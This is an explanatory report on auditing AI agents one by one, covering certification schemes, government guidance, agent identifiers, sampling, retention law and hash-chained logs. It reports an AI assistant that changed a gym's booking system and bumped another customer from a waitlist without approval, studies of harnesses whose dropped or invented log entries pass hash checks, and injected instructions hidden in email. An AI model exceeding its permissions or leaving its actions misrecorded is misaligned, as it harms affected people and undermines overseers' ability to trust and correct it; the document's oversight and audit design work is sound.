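An auditor can do little with an override rate or a list of approved changes without knowing which agent it belongs to. Some audit firms now examine AI agents one at a time, and cybersecurity agencies advise companies to give every agent its own identity. There are good reasons to examine agents individually, but most of the evidence that this is becoming normal comes from companies that sell the examinations.

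### How well documented the trend is

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls, some for risks that SOC 2 does not specifically address, such as unauthorised actions by an agent. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February. It collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC issues the certificate and tests the agent's behaviour in thousands of hostile scenarios, repeating the tests every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation.

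In August 2026 KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff and turns their expertise into material for client work. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, and lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey as other holders of the certificate. KPMG's certificate covers only aIQ Capture, so it isn't evidence about other agents the firm might build on the same model.

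The AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027, so few vendors could show a customer this certification today.

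It is too early to know how much an AIUC-1 certificate is worth. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. That would give AIUC a reason to be strict if it bears a large part of those losses itself.

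AIUC-1 also has no definition of "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor in the example could certify Agent A, leave out Agent B and still advertise an AIUC-1 certificate. The insurer that uses Agent B would have to read the report's scope to notice the omission.

Government advice is better evidence that the idea has support outside the audit industry, because governments don't sell audit certificates. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies, including CISA, from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The full text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agencies advise developers to build each agent as a distinct identity with its own cryptographic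 keys and certificates. An agent can use such a key to prove its identity. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that the agencies want continuous logging of what agents do and which tools they use. The guidance is about security and does not require auditors to ask for any evidence.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project that would help companies tell agents from people, tie each action to the agent that took it and link agents to the users they work for. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a talk by one of its authors. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,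 the page of the NIST centre behind the project, still invites comments and offers a summary of the responses instead of a practice guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

No published survey appears to measure how many auditors ask for evidence on each agent, or whether the number is rising. AIUC counted more than 60 security leaders in its consortium in February and more than 250 in August. But it drew the first group from the 500 largest US companies and the second from the 1,000 largest, and members don't necessarily ask suppliers for evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* reports that KPMG, which also holds a certificate, sells assurance on AI systems. Firms therefore clearly offer these examinations, but there is much less evidence of how many customers want them.

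Auditors still ask about models as well as agents. They may want a model's lineage, a record of where it came from, which versions preceded it and how it has been retrained. They may also want records of drift, the gradual change in a model's performance as its input data changes. The audit firm Baker Tilly includes model versions and declining performance in its suggestions for SOC 2, and AIUC asks for both in its list of evidence on agents.

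The AICPA's points of focus on AI are still drafts, so for now SOC 2 auditors have to decide for themselves what evidence on AI to request. One might ask for Agent A's instructions and permissions, and another only for the name and version of the model. A vendor that changes auditors may find that last year's evidence covers few of the new auditor's requests.

### Why records on the model are not enough

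Legal duties seldom apply to a model itself. The GDPR's Article 22 applies to decisions, HIPAA's access rules apply to users and systems that handle health data, and the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on how a system is used. The main exception is the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which requires their makers to document them and give information to companies that build on them. An auditor could not tell from a file on the model behind Agents A and B that one agent must comply with HIPAA and the other with the AI Act.

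The agents also differ in what they can do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argued in its *Response to Consultation* that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". It was responding to a consultation on the use of AI by banks and insurers, run by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC profits if regulators agree, but the point is easy to check. Even if a model answered 95% of medical test questions correctly, an auditor would still not know whether Agent A can open psychiatric notes or whether Agent B can email a price before anyone has looked at it.

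GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident in Australia in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The user had not approved either change. The same model without write access to the bookings could at most have suggested these changes, so an investigator would need to know what the assistant had permission to alter, as well as which model it used.

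When an agent works under a person's login, the log doesn't show which of them acted, as in the HIPAA example of the nurse whose account appeared to open 900 files overnight. But sometimes an agent should have only the same access as the person it is helping. If a nurse asks Agent A to find a patient's scan, it should not be able to show her files she isn't allowed to see. The log then needs to identify both the nurse and Agent A.

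For this purpose, NIST is considering OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. The nurse logs in and authorises Agent A. A server then issues the agent a token, a digital pass that states what the agent may do and for how long. An extension of OAuth allows the token to name Agent A as the one acting and the nurse as the person it is acting for. The records system can check the token before opening the file and write both names in the log.

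An agent's behaviour can also change while its model's version number stays the same. The Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry group, points out that an agent may act differently depending on its context, the tools available and the responses it gets from other systems. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including new instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and approval thresholds, and changes to the agent's memory. If the vendor lets Agent B keep notes on earlier applicants, for example, those notes might affect the next applicant's price, although the model's file would show no change.

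Repeating the whole assessment after every such change would be slow, so AIUC prefers to repeat only the parts a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. For a new memory feature, the vendor might test whether prices depend on the order of applicants but skip the test of the stop button. This only works if the vendor has a dated list of changes to each agent.

Agents also pass tasks to each other, and an agent may create further agents for complex work (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Agent A might ask a second agent to summarise a 60-page file and a third to compare the summary with the health plan's rules. If the refusal is wrong, the plan needs to know whether the error arose in the summary or in the comparison. A log that attributes all three steps to "the model" would not show where the error arose.

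Finally, the vendor may need to stop one agent while the others keep running, which it can't do if they share a credential (see the HIPAA section). The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to have ways to interrupt or halt agents. If Agent B starts overcharging people, patients who depend on Agent A for treatment approval should not have to wait.

### How a pooled sample can miss an agent

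An auditor who takes one random sample from the combined log of all agents may learn nothing about the smaller ones. Suppose the vendor's agents carry out 100,000 actions in a month and Agent B accounts for 2,000 of them, or 2%. By the same calculation as for missing approvals in the SOC 2 section, the chance that a sample of 25 contains nothing from Agent B is

0.98^25 ≈ 0.60

The auditor therefore has about a 60% chance of sampling none of Agent B's actions. They would need to sample 149 actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of Agent B's.

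One action is also weak evidence about an agent. Suppose a fifth of Agent B's actions lack a record of the data it used. Those actions make up only 0.4% of the combined log, so an auditor who samples 25 actions from that log has roughly a 10% chance of finding one. If all 25 come from Agent B, the chance is above 99%. Both samples take the same work, but the auditor can draw the second only if each log entry identifies the agent.

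A pooled sample is adequate when one control works the same way for every agent. If all actions pass through a single program that blocks any agent without a valid credential, the auditor can test that program and check that no agent can bypass it. Price limits and reviews of refusals differ from agent to agent, so a good result for one agent is weak evidence about another.

Sampling each agent separately quickly becomes a lot of work. An auditor who takes 25 actions from each of 40 agents has to examine 1,000 actions. The auditor would probably take a full sample from agents that set prices or recommend refusals, and a few actions from one that books meeting rooms.

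### What the evidence consists of

The table gives one possible set of records for an agent. For risky uses, AIUC suggests a longer list that also includes test results, known limitations and the plan for leaving a supplier.

| Record | What it might contain | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Purpose, responsible employee, model and supplier | Whether every credential in use belongs to an agent on the register |
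| Permissions | Data and tools the agent may use, and limits on amounts | Whether Agent A can open a psychiatric file in a test |
| Change history | Dated versions of the instructions, tools, settings and model | Whether the version live on 3 March was the approved one |
| Action log | Documents retrieved, tools used, results and actions taken | Whether a price that Agent B emailed matches the one it calculated |
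| Approvals and overrides | Who decided, when, and what the agent had proposed | Whether the approval came before the action |
| Retirement | Date of shutdown, cancelled credentials, location of old logs | Whether the old credential still works |

The auditor should first check that the register is complete, because an agent missing from it will probably escape all the other checks. It helps to compare the register with a second source, as it does with the list of software changes in a SOC 2 examination. If the register lists 12 agents but 14 credentials appear in the model supplier's usage records, someone needs to explain the two extra credentials.

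Each agent also needs an owner who is accountable for it. "The AI team" is a poor choice of owner because no specific person has to respond when Agent A's refusals double. Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial guide to AIUC-1, lists requirements to have a change approval policy that states who is responsible for what, and to record inputs, outputs and related data in tamper-evident storage, which reveals later changes.

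Records and tests work best together. AIUC describes an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company first shows the auditor which payment tools the agent may use, the limits on amounts and the records of past payments. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. An auditor could test a €600 limit on Agent B's monthly prices in the same way, by submitting an invented applicant whose medical history should produce a price of €700.

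There is some dispute over whether companies should also keep an agent's reasoning, the text a model generates as it works through a task. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report mentions such logs as a way to document and explain what agents do. AIUC objects that the text may not reflect the steps the model took, as the report acknowledges in an annex. Keeping it can also expose private data and trade secrets. AIUC would rather companies keep what outsiders can verify, such as documents retrieved, tools used, permissions exercised and human approvals, and mark any reasoning summary as unverified.

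AIUC is largely right about this. If Agent B's reasoning mentions only the applicant's age but the log shows that it opened a psychiatric report, the insurer should investigate the report. Reasoning text may still be worth keeping for a short time because it can give an investigator a useful lead, especially when the agent has misread a document.

### A proposed log format

Companies that want to record agents' actions in a common format have few formats to choose from. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif works for the company CyberSecAI.

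Sharif's draft has no official standing. Individuals can submit drafts to the IETF, which lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual draft that is not on any route to publication. The second version, dated 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027 and carries the IETF's usual notice against citing such drafts as anything other than "work in progress".

Every record in the proposed format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. An action might be a tool call, a decision, a task passed to another agent or a referral to a person. If Agent A handed a patient's file to a summarising agent, the record would have to name that agent.

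Another field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A decision to block an action or refer it to a person needs a record written beforehand, because a later entry can't prove that the agent waited. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, the draft also requires a prior record for any action that changes something outside the agent. Agent B would have to log its authorisation to email a price before sending the email.

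Each record also contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. Leaving out the details of formatting, the rule is

previous hash in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

where SHA-256 is a standard method for calculating hashes. Suppose someone changes the third record of a session from "denied" to "success". Its hash changes, but the fourth record still contains the old one, and a checking program will report the mismatch.

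However, an intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later hash. Digital signatures and timestamps from an outside service make this harder, but the draft leaves both optional. The agent signs records with its own key, so an intruder who steals that key can sign false ones. Each session also starts a new chain, so someone could delete an entire session without breaking any link. A vendor could guard against both rewriting and deletion by sending its customer the latest hashes and a list of sessions every hour.

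The draft handles privacy by storing hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. The insurer can use a hash to prove that Agent B received exactly the medical letter an applicant sent, as long as it has kept the letter. It can't use the hash to explain the price after deleting the letter, so it would still need the separate decision file described in the GDPR section. Hashing also doesn't always hide the data. If the input is an age, for example, anyone can calculate the hashes of all ages from 0 to 120 and see which one matches.

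Several useful fields are optional, including the model's name and any human override. An insurer that logged only the mandatory fields could find all of Agent B's actions but not all actions by a faulty version of the model. It also could not use the log to show that an underwriter had corrected a price.

Sharif presents the format as a way to meet Article 12 of the AI Act, but describes the Act incorrectly. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although the EU had already postponed it for high-risk systems. Sharif also reads Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, but that paragraph sets out the purposes logs must serve. A vendor can use the draft as a list of ideas, but following it would not prove compliance with the Act.

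### What counts as one agent

Companies may reasonably object that "each agent" has no clear meaning. If Agent A handles 2,000 requests a day and creates 40 helpers for each, the vendor runs 80,000 helpers a day, most of which exist for a few minutes. A register that listed every helper with an owner and a retirement date would be useless. NIST's paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

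A company can solve much of this problem by using several identifiers instead of one.

| Identifier | Example for Agent A | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | The approved instructions, tools and permissions for prior-approval requests, version 3.2 | Who owns the agent and what it may do |
| Instance | One running copy, or one helper created for two minutes | Which copy to shut down |
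| Run | The work on one patient's request | How the agent reached this refusal |
| Model version | The release of the model that the instance used | Which other agents a faulty release may affect |

Only the definition needs an owner and an entry in the register. The 80,000 helpers might come from just three definitions, one each for finding documents, summarising them and comparing them with the plan's rules. Software can record which agent created each helper and give the helper a credential that expires when it finishes its work. An auditor would then examine the three definitions and a sample of runs.

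Sharif's format requires an identifier for the instance, a software version and a session, but it has no separate identifier for the definition and makes the model's name optional. A vendor that adopted it would still have to add an identifier for the definition and always record the model's name.

The arrangement is harder to apply when an agent writes the instructions for its own helpers, because nobody has approved the helpers' definitions in advance. The vendor can log the instructions as the agent generates them and prevent any helper from having more permissions than the agent that created it. That limits the damage a badly instructed helper can do, but an auditor would still have less to examine before the helper acts.

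A vendor can also define its agents in a way that serves its own interests. If it registered Agents A and B as a single "insurance assistant", it would have half as many entries to maintain and could hide the differences between them. Agents with different purposes, permissions or legal duties should have separate definitions, whatever the vendor calls its product.

### Faults that involve several agents

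Keeping separate records for each agent can make a fault in their shared model harder to notice. Suppose the supplier updates the model on 4 May. Agent A's wrongful refusals then rise from 2% to 3%, and Agent B's pricing errors rise from 1% to 1.5%. Neither increase is large enough to trigger an alert, and a different employee reviews each agent's figures. Someone who compared all the agents before and after 4 May would be more likely to suspect the model.

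Security weaknesses spread in the same way. In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language model they contain. If an instruction that an attacker hid in an email works on one agent, the vendor should test it on every other agent that uses the same model.

This is a good reason to keep records on models as well, and to put the model version in every agent's log. The vendor could then list every action a faulty version performed, across all agents. An auditor could also examine the supplier's model records once and rely on them for several agents. AIUC accepts that shared models are a separate risk, and suggests that financial institutions monitor how many businesses or departments depend on the same model.

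Other failures arise between agents. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Five Eyes agencies' warning that a fault in one component can spread through later steps and affect the whole system. Suppose a summarising agent turns "family history of diabetes" into "diabetes", and a pricing agent then adds the surcharge for a diabetic. The applicant pays too much, even though the pricing agent followed its rules and the summarising agent may pass its own tests if they allow a small share of errors.

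To trace such an error, the insurer needs a record of each handover, including what one agent sent and the next received. It also needs to test the agents together to catch such errors before a customer complains. For example, it could put 200 medical letters through the whole process and compare the final prices with an experienced underwriter's. AIUC recommends testing interactions between agents for this reason, and distinguishes an agent from the "agentic system" in which one or more agents work with data, tools and people.

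The AI Act also applies to systems, so the summarising agent and Agent B might together form a single high-risk system. A vendor with perfect records on each agent would still have to show that the combination met the Act's requirements. Auditors therefore also need evidence on the whole process, but they can hardly examine it if they can't tell the agents apart.

### Cost and privacy

The records are fairly cheap to keep. Software can generate most of the log, and a half-hour review of each agent's permissions every quarter would take 80 hours a year for 40 agents. Investigating alerts, testing agents after changes and hiring auditors cost much more. Audit firms have a financial interest in examining each agent separately, since 40 examinations bring in more money than one.

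KPMG sells independent certification of AI agents but does not recommend it for every agent. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal responsible for its ethical use of AI in the US, told CFO Dive that the level of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact. She also said that KPMG's own certificate did not eliminate risk, and that monitoring and human accountability were still necessary.

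More detailed logs are also more intrusive. A record of every task that a nurse gives Agent A also shows how quickly she works and when she takes breaks. Sharif suggests identifying a person who overrides an agent by a pseudonym or job role, which protects staff from casual curiosity. But an auditor must be able to find out who the person was to check whether they had the training and authority to decide. The company could store the names separately, let only a few people look them up, and log each lookup.

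An agent that books meeting rooms probably needs only a line in the register, its own credential and a short log. Its owner should reconsider this if the agent's permissions change, because an agent that can read doctors' calendars, for instance, may see patients' names.

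## Two agents on one model, compared under the four regimes

On 1 June 2028, the vendor's two agents each handle a case in the same minute. Agent A recommends that a US health plan refuse to cover a knee scan. Because it is a Medicare Advantage plan, a qualified health professional has to review the refusal before it goes out. Agent B prices a health policy for an applicant in the EU and emails her the result.

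### The two records

Both cases are invented. A log could record them like this:

| Field | Agent A: refused scan | Agent B: insurance price |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 to 10:14:52 | 10:14:30 to 10:14:40 |
| Agent | Agent A, instance 7 | Agent B, instance 2 |
| Run | 58213 | 58214 |
| Model version | M 4.2 | M 4.2 |
| Instructions version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Acted for | The health plan, on a doctor's request for member 20771 | The insurer, on application 6630 |
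| Permission used | Read X-ray and physiotherapy files; recommend, but not refuse | Read medical letters, with the applicant's explicit consent of 28 May; email prices up to €600 a month |
| Data consulted | X-ray report of 20 May; physiotherapy notes from 4 May | Application form; doctor's letter of 12 May |
| Tool calls | Opened two documents, looked up the plan's rule on knee scans, sent the case to a doctor | Opened two documents, ran the pricing formula, sent an email |
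| Output | Recommend refusal: less than six weeks of physiotherapy | €310 a month: €175 base price, €135 surcharge for diabetes |
| Reviewer | Dr Ortiz, orthopaedic surgeon, opened the file at 13:02 | Nobody before the email; Ms Weber, underwriter, on 9 June after a complaint |
| Reviewer's decision | Refused at 13:11 | Price reduced to €175 |
| Reason | "Four weeks of physiotherapy, no sign of a tear. Can apply again from 15 June." | "The letter reports diabetes in the family. The applicant does not have it." |

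None of the four regimes lists all of these fields. In the next table, a regime "needs" a field if a company would struggle to meet that regime's duties without the field.

| Field | Question it answers | Regimes that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Did the review come before the decision took effect? | All four |
| Agent | Which software acted, and who is responsible for it? | AI Act, HIPAA, SOC 2 |
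| Run | Which log entries belong to this case? | All four |
| Model version | Which other cases may contain the same fault? | AI Act, SOC 2 |
| Instructions version | Which rules did the agent follow, and who approved them? | GDPR, AI Act, SOC 2 |
| Acted for | Which company must answer for this, and whose data did it use? | GDPR, HIPAA |
| Permission used | Was the agent allowed to do this? | GDPR, HIPAA, SOC 2 |
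| Data consulted | What led to the result, and did the agent see more than it needed? | GDPR, HIPAA |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do besides generating text? | AI Act, HIPAA, SOC 2 |
| Output | What did the agent recommend or decide? | GDPR, AI Act |
| Reviewer | Did this person have the training and authority to decide? | GDPR, AI Act |
| Reviewer's decision | Did a person change the result? | GDPR, AI Act |
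| Reason | Did the person consider this particular case? | GDPR |

HIPAA has little bearing on the last four fields. Agent A's record needs them because of Medicare's rules on refusals, and because the vendor may have promised the health plan that a doctor reviews each refusal. That promise would also bring the fields into the SOC 2 examination.

Who writes each field affects what it can prove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own chat window records that a user confirmed this. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server has none on file. The chat entry therefore proves only that somebody's account registered a click. For the same reason,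 the health plan's case system, rather than Agent A, should record Dr Ortiz's decision under her own login.

### Deleting the agent identifier

If the vendor's log has no field for the agent, anyone who reads the two full records can still guess which is which, because only one contains an insurance price. Other systems hold much less. The health plan's access log, for example, might show only that "M 4.2" opened the physiotherapy notes of member 20771 at 10:14:21. The appeal-letter agent from the HIPAA section runs on the same model and sometimes opens the same kind of notes, so this entry would not show which agent opened them.

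| Question | With the identifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent opened the notes? | Agent A | Agent A or the appeals agent |
| Did it stay within its permissions? | Yes, according to the register | Unknown, because the two agents have different permissions |
| Which instructions was it following? | Version 3.2 for prior approvals | Version 3.2 of some agent's instructions |
| Which credential should the vendor cancel if the access was improper? | Agent A's | Possibly both, which also stops the innocent agent |
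| Which employee has to investigate? | Agent A's owner | Nobody in particular |
| How often does this agent open files it doesn't need? | Count its entries | No reliable count |

Both companies can still answer some questions after the deletion. The insurer can tell the applicant that €135 of her price was a surcharge for diabetes and that the agent had misread a letter. The plan can show that Dr Ortiz opened the file before refusing the scan. A company could therefore answer individual complaints quite well for years and discover the gap only when it had to investigate improper access or give an auditor a complete list of one agent's actions.

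The vendor might recover the identity from another system that links run numbers to agents, but only if the health plan's log includes the run number and the vendor keeps the other system's records for as long as the log is kept. A draft audit architecture submitted to the IETF describes a related weakness in existing audit mechanisms, which often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task or what authority the agent had at the time.

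### The four regimes side by side

| | GDPR | AI Act | HIPAA | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Processing personal data; Article 22 if software alone makes a decision with serious effects | A high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | A covered entity or business associate handling ePHI | A customer's demand or contract |
| What must be logged | No list; enough to prove compliance and explain decisions | Events relevant to risks and monitoring; a fixed list only for remote biometric identification | Activity in systems with ePHI; no list of events | Whatever the vendor's controls require, if that meets the criteria |
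| How long | No longer than necessary | Logs at least six months; technical documentation ten years | Required documentation six years; lawyers dispute whether this includes raw logs | The vendor decides |
| Must a person review? | On request, if the company relies on contract or consent | People must be able to intervene; two must confirm a biometric match | No, but some other US laws require it for refusals | Only if the vendor promises it |
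| Who can demand the record | The person concerned (their data and an explanation), data protection authorities, courts | Market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office | HHS; patients can see their health records but not the access log | The auditor, and customers if their contracts allow it |
| Penalty | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% for these duties | Civil penalties; criminal ones for some intentional violations | No fine; exceptions, a qualified opinion, lost customers |

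One record format can serve both agents, but the vendor runs into problems if it keeps everything in one log store under one policy. The vendor can't just choose the strictest rule in each row, because the GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, while the AI Act and HIPAA set minimum retention periods.

Some duties overlap. Under the amended Article 27 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the insurer can refer to its GDPR impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment for Agent B instead of repeating the analysis. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

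### Six months or six years

Storage costs give the vendor little reason to delete anything. If its agents make 10,000 runs a day, each with 20 events of 2 kilobytes, the log grows by

10,000 × 20 × 2 KB = 400 MB a day

or about 73 gigabytes in six months and 876 gigabytes in six years. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge, the full six years would cost less than $20 a month to store.

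The vendor could keep Agent A's short entries for six years to be safe under HIPAA, but it should not keep personal data about Agent B's applicants that long without a specific reason. Under German law, for example, an applicant who discovered the overcharge in June 2028 could normally sue until the end of 2031, so the insurer would need such a reason to keep her data until 2034.

Deleting everything after six months causes a different problem. If the vendor's SOC 2 examination covers all of 2028 and the auditor arrives in January 2029, half the year's entries will be gone. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for 12 months, partly because of audit cycles. Even that is slightly too short here, since the first entries from January 2028 would be deleted while the auditor was still working.

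The vendor could set separate periods for each agent:

| Record | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Short entries without medical details | Six years | 15 months |
| Decision file with inputs, output, review and reason | Ten years, the usual period for Medicare Advantage records | Until the period for claims ends |
| Full prompts and intermediate text | 30 days, or longer in a dispute | Six months if the agent logs them, or longer in a dispute |

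These periods are suggestions, and the vendor can apply them automatically only if every entry identifies its agent.

For Agent B, the duty to keep logs for the first six months is also somewhat uncertain. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU law requires it to keep, which should cover logs under the AI Act. But the AI Act allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum, so an applicant could argue that her right to erasure takes priority. The insurer has the better argument, because otherwise people could remove evidence that authorities need to investigate a faulty system. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines on the two laws. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that they could adopt the final guidelines by the end of the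 year.

### Full prompts

A prompt is everything an agent sends to the model, including its instructions and any documents it has retrieved. Logging full prompts lets investigators see exactly what the model received, but it makes the log much larger. If each event took 200 kilobytes instead of 2, six years of logs would need almost 88 terabytes.

Privacy is a bigger problem than log size. Agent A's prompt about the knee scan might include physiotherapy notes that mention the patient takes antidepressants. An engineer who opens the log to diagnose a slow database query would then see that too. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule limits that kind of use, and a plan can hardly comply if everyone who needs a timestamp also sees the medical file. The GDPR's data minimisation rule creates the same difficulty for Agent B.

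The vendor can log references instead, such as the document's number and version, the pages retrieved and the version of the instructions. An investigator with the right permissions can then reconstruct the prompt. Ms Weber needed only the reference to the doctor's letter to find Agent B's mistake.

An investigator cannot reconstruct a prompt from references if someone has since corrected the notes and the system kept only the new version. If the software cut off the last two pages because the prompt was too long, the reconstruction will include two pages that the model never received. Full prompts are therefore worth keeping for a short time in a separate store that few people can access, with every access logged.

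Agent B may have to keep any full prompts it records for at least six months. The AI Act's minimum retention period covers the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, and an authority could reasonably count automatically saved prompts among them. The Act doesn't expressly require Agent B to record full prompts, so a vendor that wants to hold less health data is safer not recording them than deleting them early.

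### How hash chaining works

One formula for the kind of hash chain that Sharif proposes is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the record at position i, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record, and || joins the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, uses such a chain.

SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that divides the joined number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The three records are the base price, surcharge and total from Agent B's run, and the chain starts with h_0 = 0. In the last column, someone has changed the surcharge from €135 to €105 to make the overcharge look smaller.

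| Record | Joined number | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 = 175 | 175 | 78 | 78 |
| r_2 = 135 | 78135 | 50 | 20 (from 78105) |
| r_3 = 310 | 50310 | 64 | 37 (from 20310) |

A checking program recalculates the second hash, gets 20, and finds 50 in the log. If the culprit replaces the 50 with 20, the third hash no longer matches. If they recalculate that one too, the chain is consistent again but ends in 37. The insurer can still detect the change if the vendor sent it the original final hash, 64, on the evening of 1 June.

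The toy function is easy to cheat, because a surcharge of €232 also gives 50. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.

Chaining also reveals inserted, reordered or removed records, unless the removed records were at the end. If someone deletes r_3 and its hash, the other two records still form a valid chain, so an auditor again needs an outside copy of the latest hash. *Mandato* proposes sealing batches of records at regular intervals and having an outside service timestamp them. If the service is qualified under EU law, courts must presume that the sealed data is intact unless someone proves otherwise.

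### What a chain cannot detect

*Mandato* also claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the company that runs the agent, but this is true only of records that entered the chain.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. For Agent B, the first could be that it emails two prices below its €600 limit and logs both. In the second, it also emails a price of €700 but never logs it. The log, the hashes and the outside timestamps are identical in both, so an auditor who sees only those can't tell whether every price stayed within the limit, however strong the cryptography. Proving a violation is easier, since one authentic email with a price of €700 is enough.

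*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the point on coding agents. An agent's actions pass through a program called a harness, which runs its tools and usually writes its log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

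This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Another harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues used an unmodified version of SWE-agent and found that it had dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. In a test where one item was changed in each of 115 records, panels of three people detected 37% of the changes by majority vote. One AI model detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

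A second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. It recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and the researchers compared it with the harness's own log. An entry found only in the outside log pointed to an omission, and one found only in the harness's log pointed to an invention. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The tasks were small programming jobs, so the method may be harder to apply to agents that use dozens of outside systems.

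For Agent A, the health plan already has a second log, because its records system logs every file anyone opens. For Agent B, the insurer can use its mail server's log. If the server sent 2,000 price emails and the agent logged 1,997, someone has to trace the three missing from the agent's log. The comparison is convincing only if the agent has no other way to send email and the vendor can't edit the server's log.

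Finding Agent B's actual mistake required someone to read the doctor's letter. Even two perfect logs would not have revealed it, because both would show a price of €310 and the chain would protect the false words "surcharge for diabetes" as well as it protects any true statement.

### Erasing a person from a chained log

Suppose the applicant cancels her policy and, once the claims period ends, asks the insurer to erase her data. If the log contains her name and diagnosis, removing them changes the record and breaks the chain.

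The EDPB addressed a similar problem in *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which covers chained logs that many participants hold copies of. It says companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaching the GDPR. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the regulation. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself, such as the vendor's, but the EDPB suggests the protective measures may be useful there too.

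Routine deletion is fairly easy because the vendor can start a new chain every day and delete each one whole when its retention period ends. This doesn't help when one person asks for their data to be deleted, or when a day's chain contains records with different retention periods.

Sharif's answer is to replace the deleted record with a "tombstone" that records when and why someone removed it. The next record's hash then no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and checking programs accept the mismatch. But an employee who wanted to hide the diabetes surcharge could label the deletion a GDPR request, so an auditor would have to compare the tombstones with a separate list of genuine requests. That list needs care too, because *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgium's regulator reprimanded a company in 2022 for logging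 too much about people's erasure requests.

The usual remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain. Agent B's chained record would contain the time, agent, run, versions, type of action, a random reference number and a hash. The applicant's name, her letter, the price and Ms Weber's reason would be in an ordinary database under the same reference number. The software would calculate the hash from the letter and a salt, a long random number also kept in the database. Without the salt, nobody could test guesses about what the letter said.

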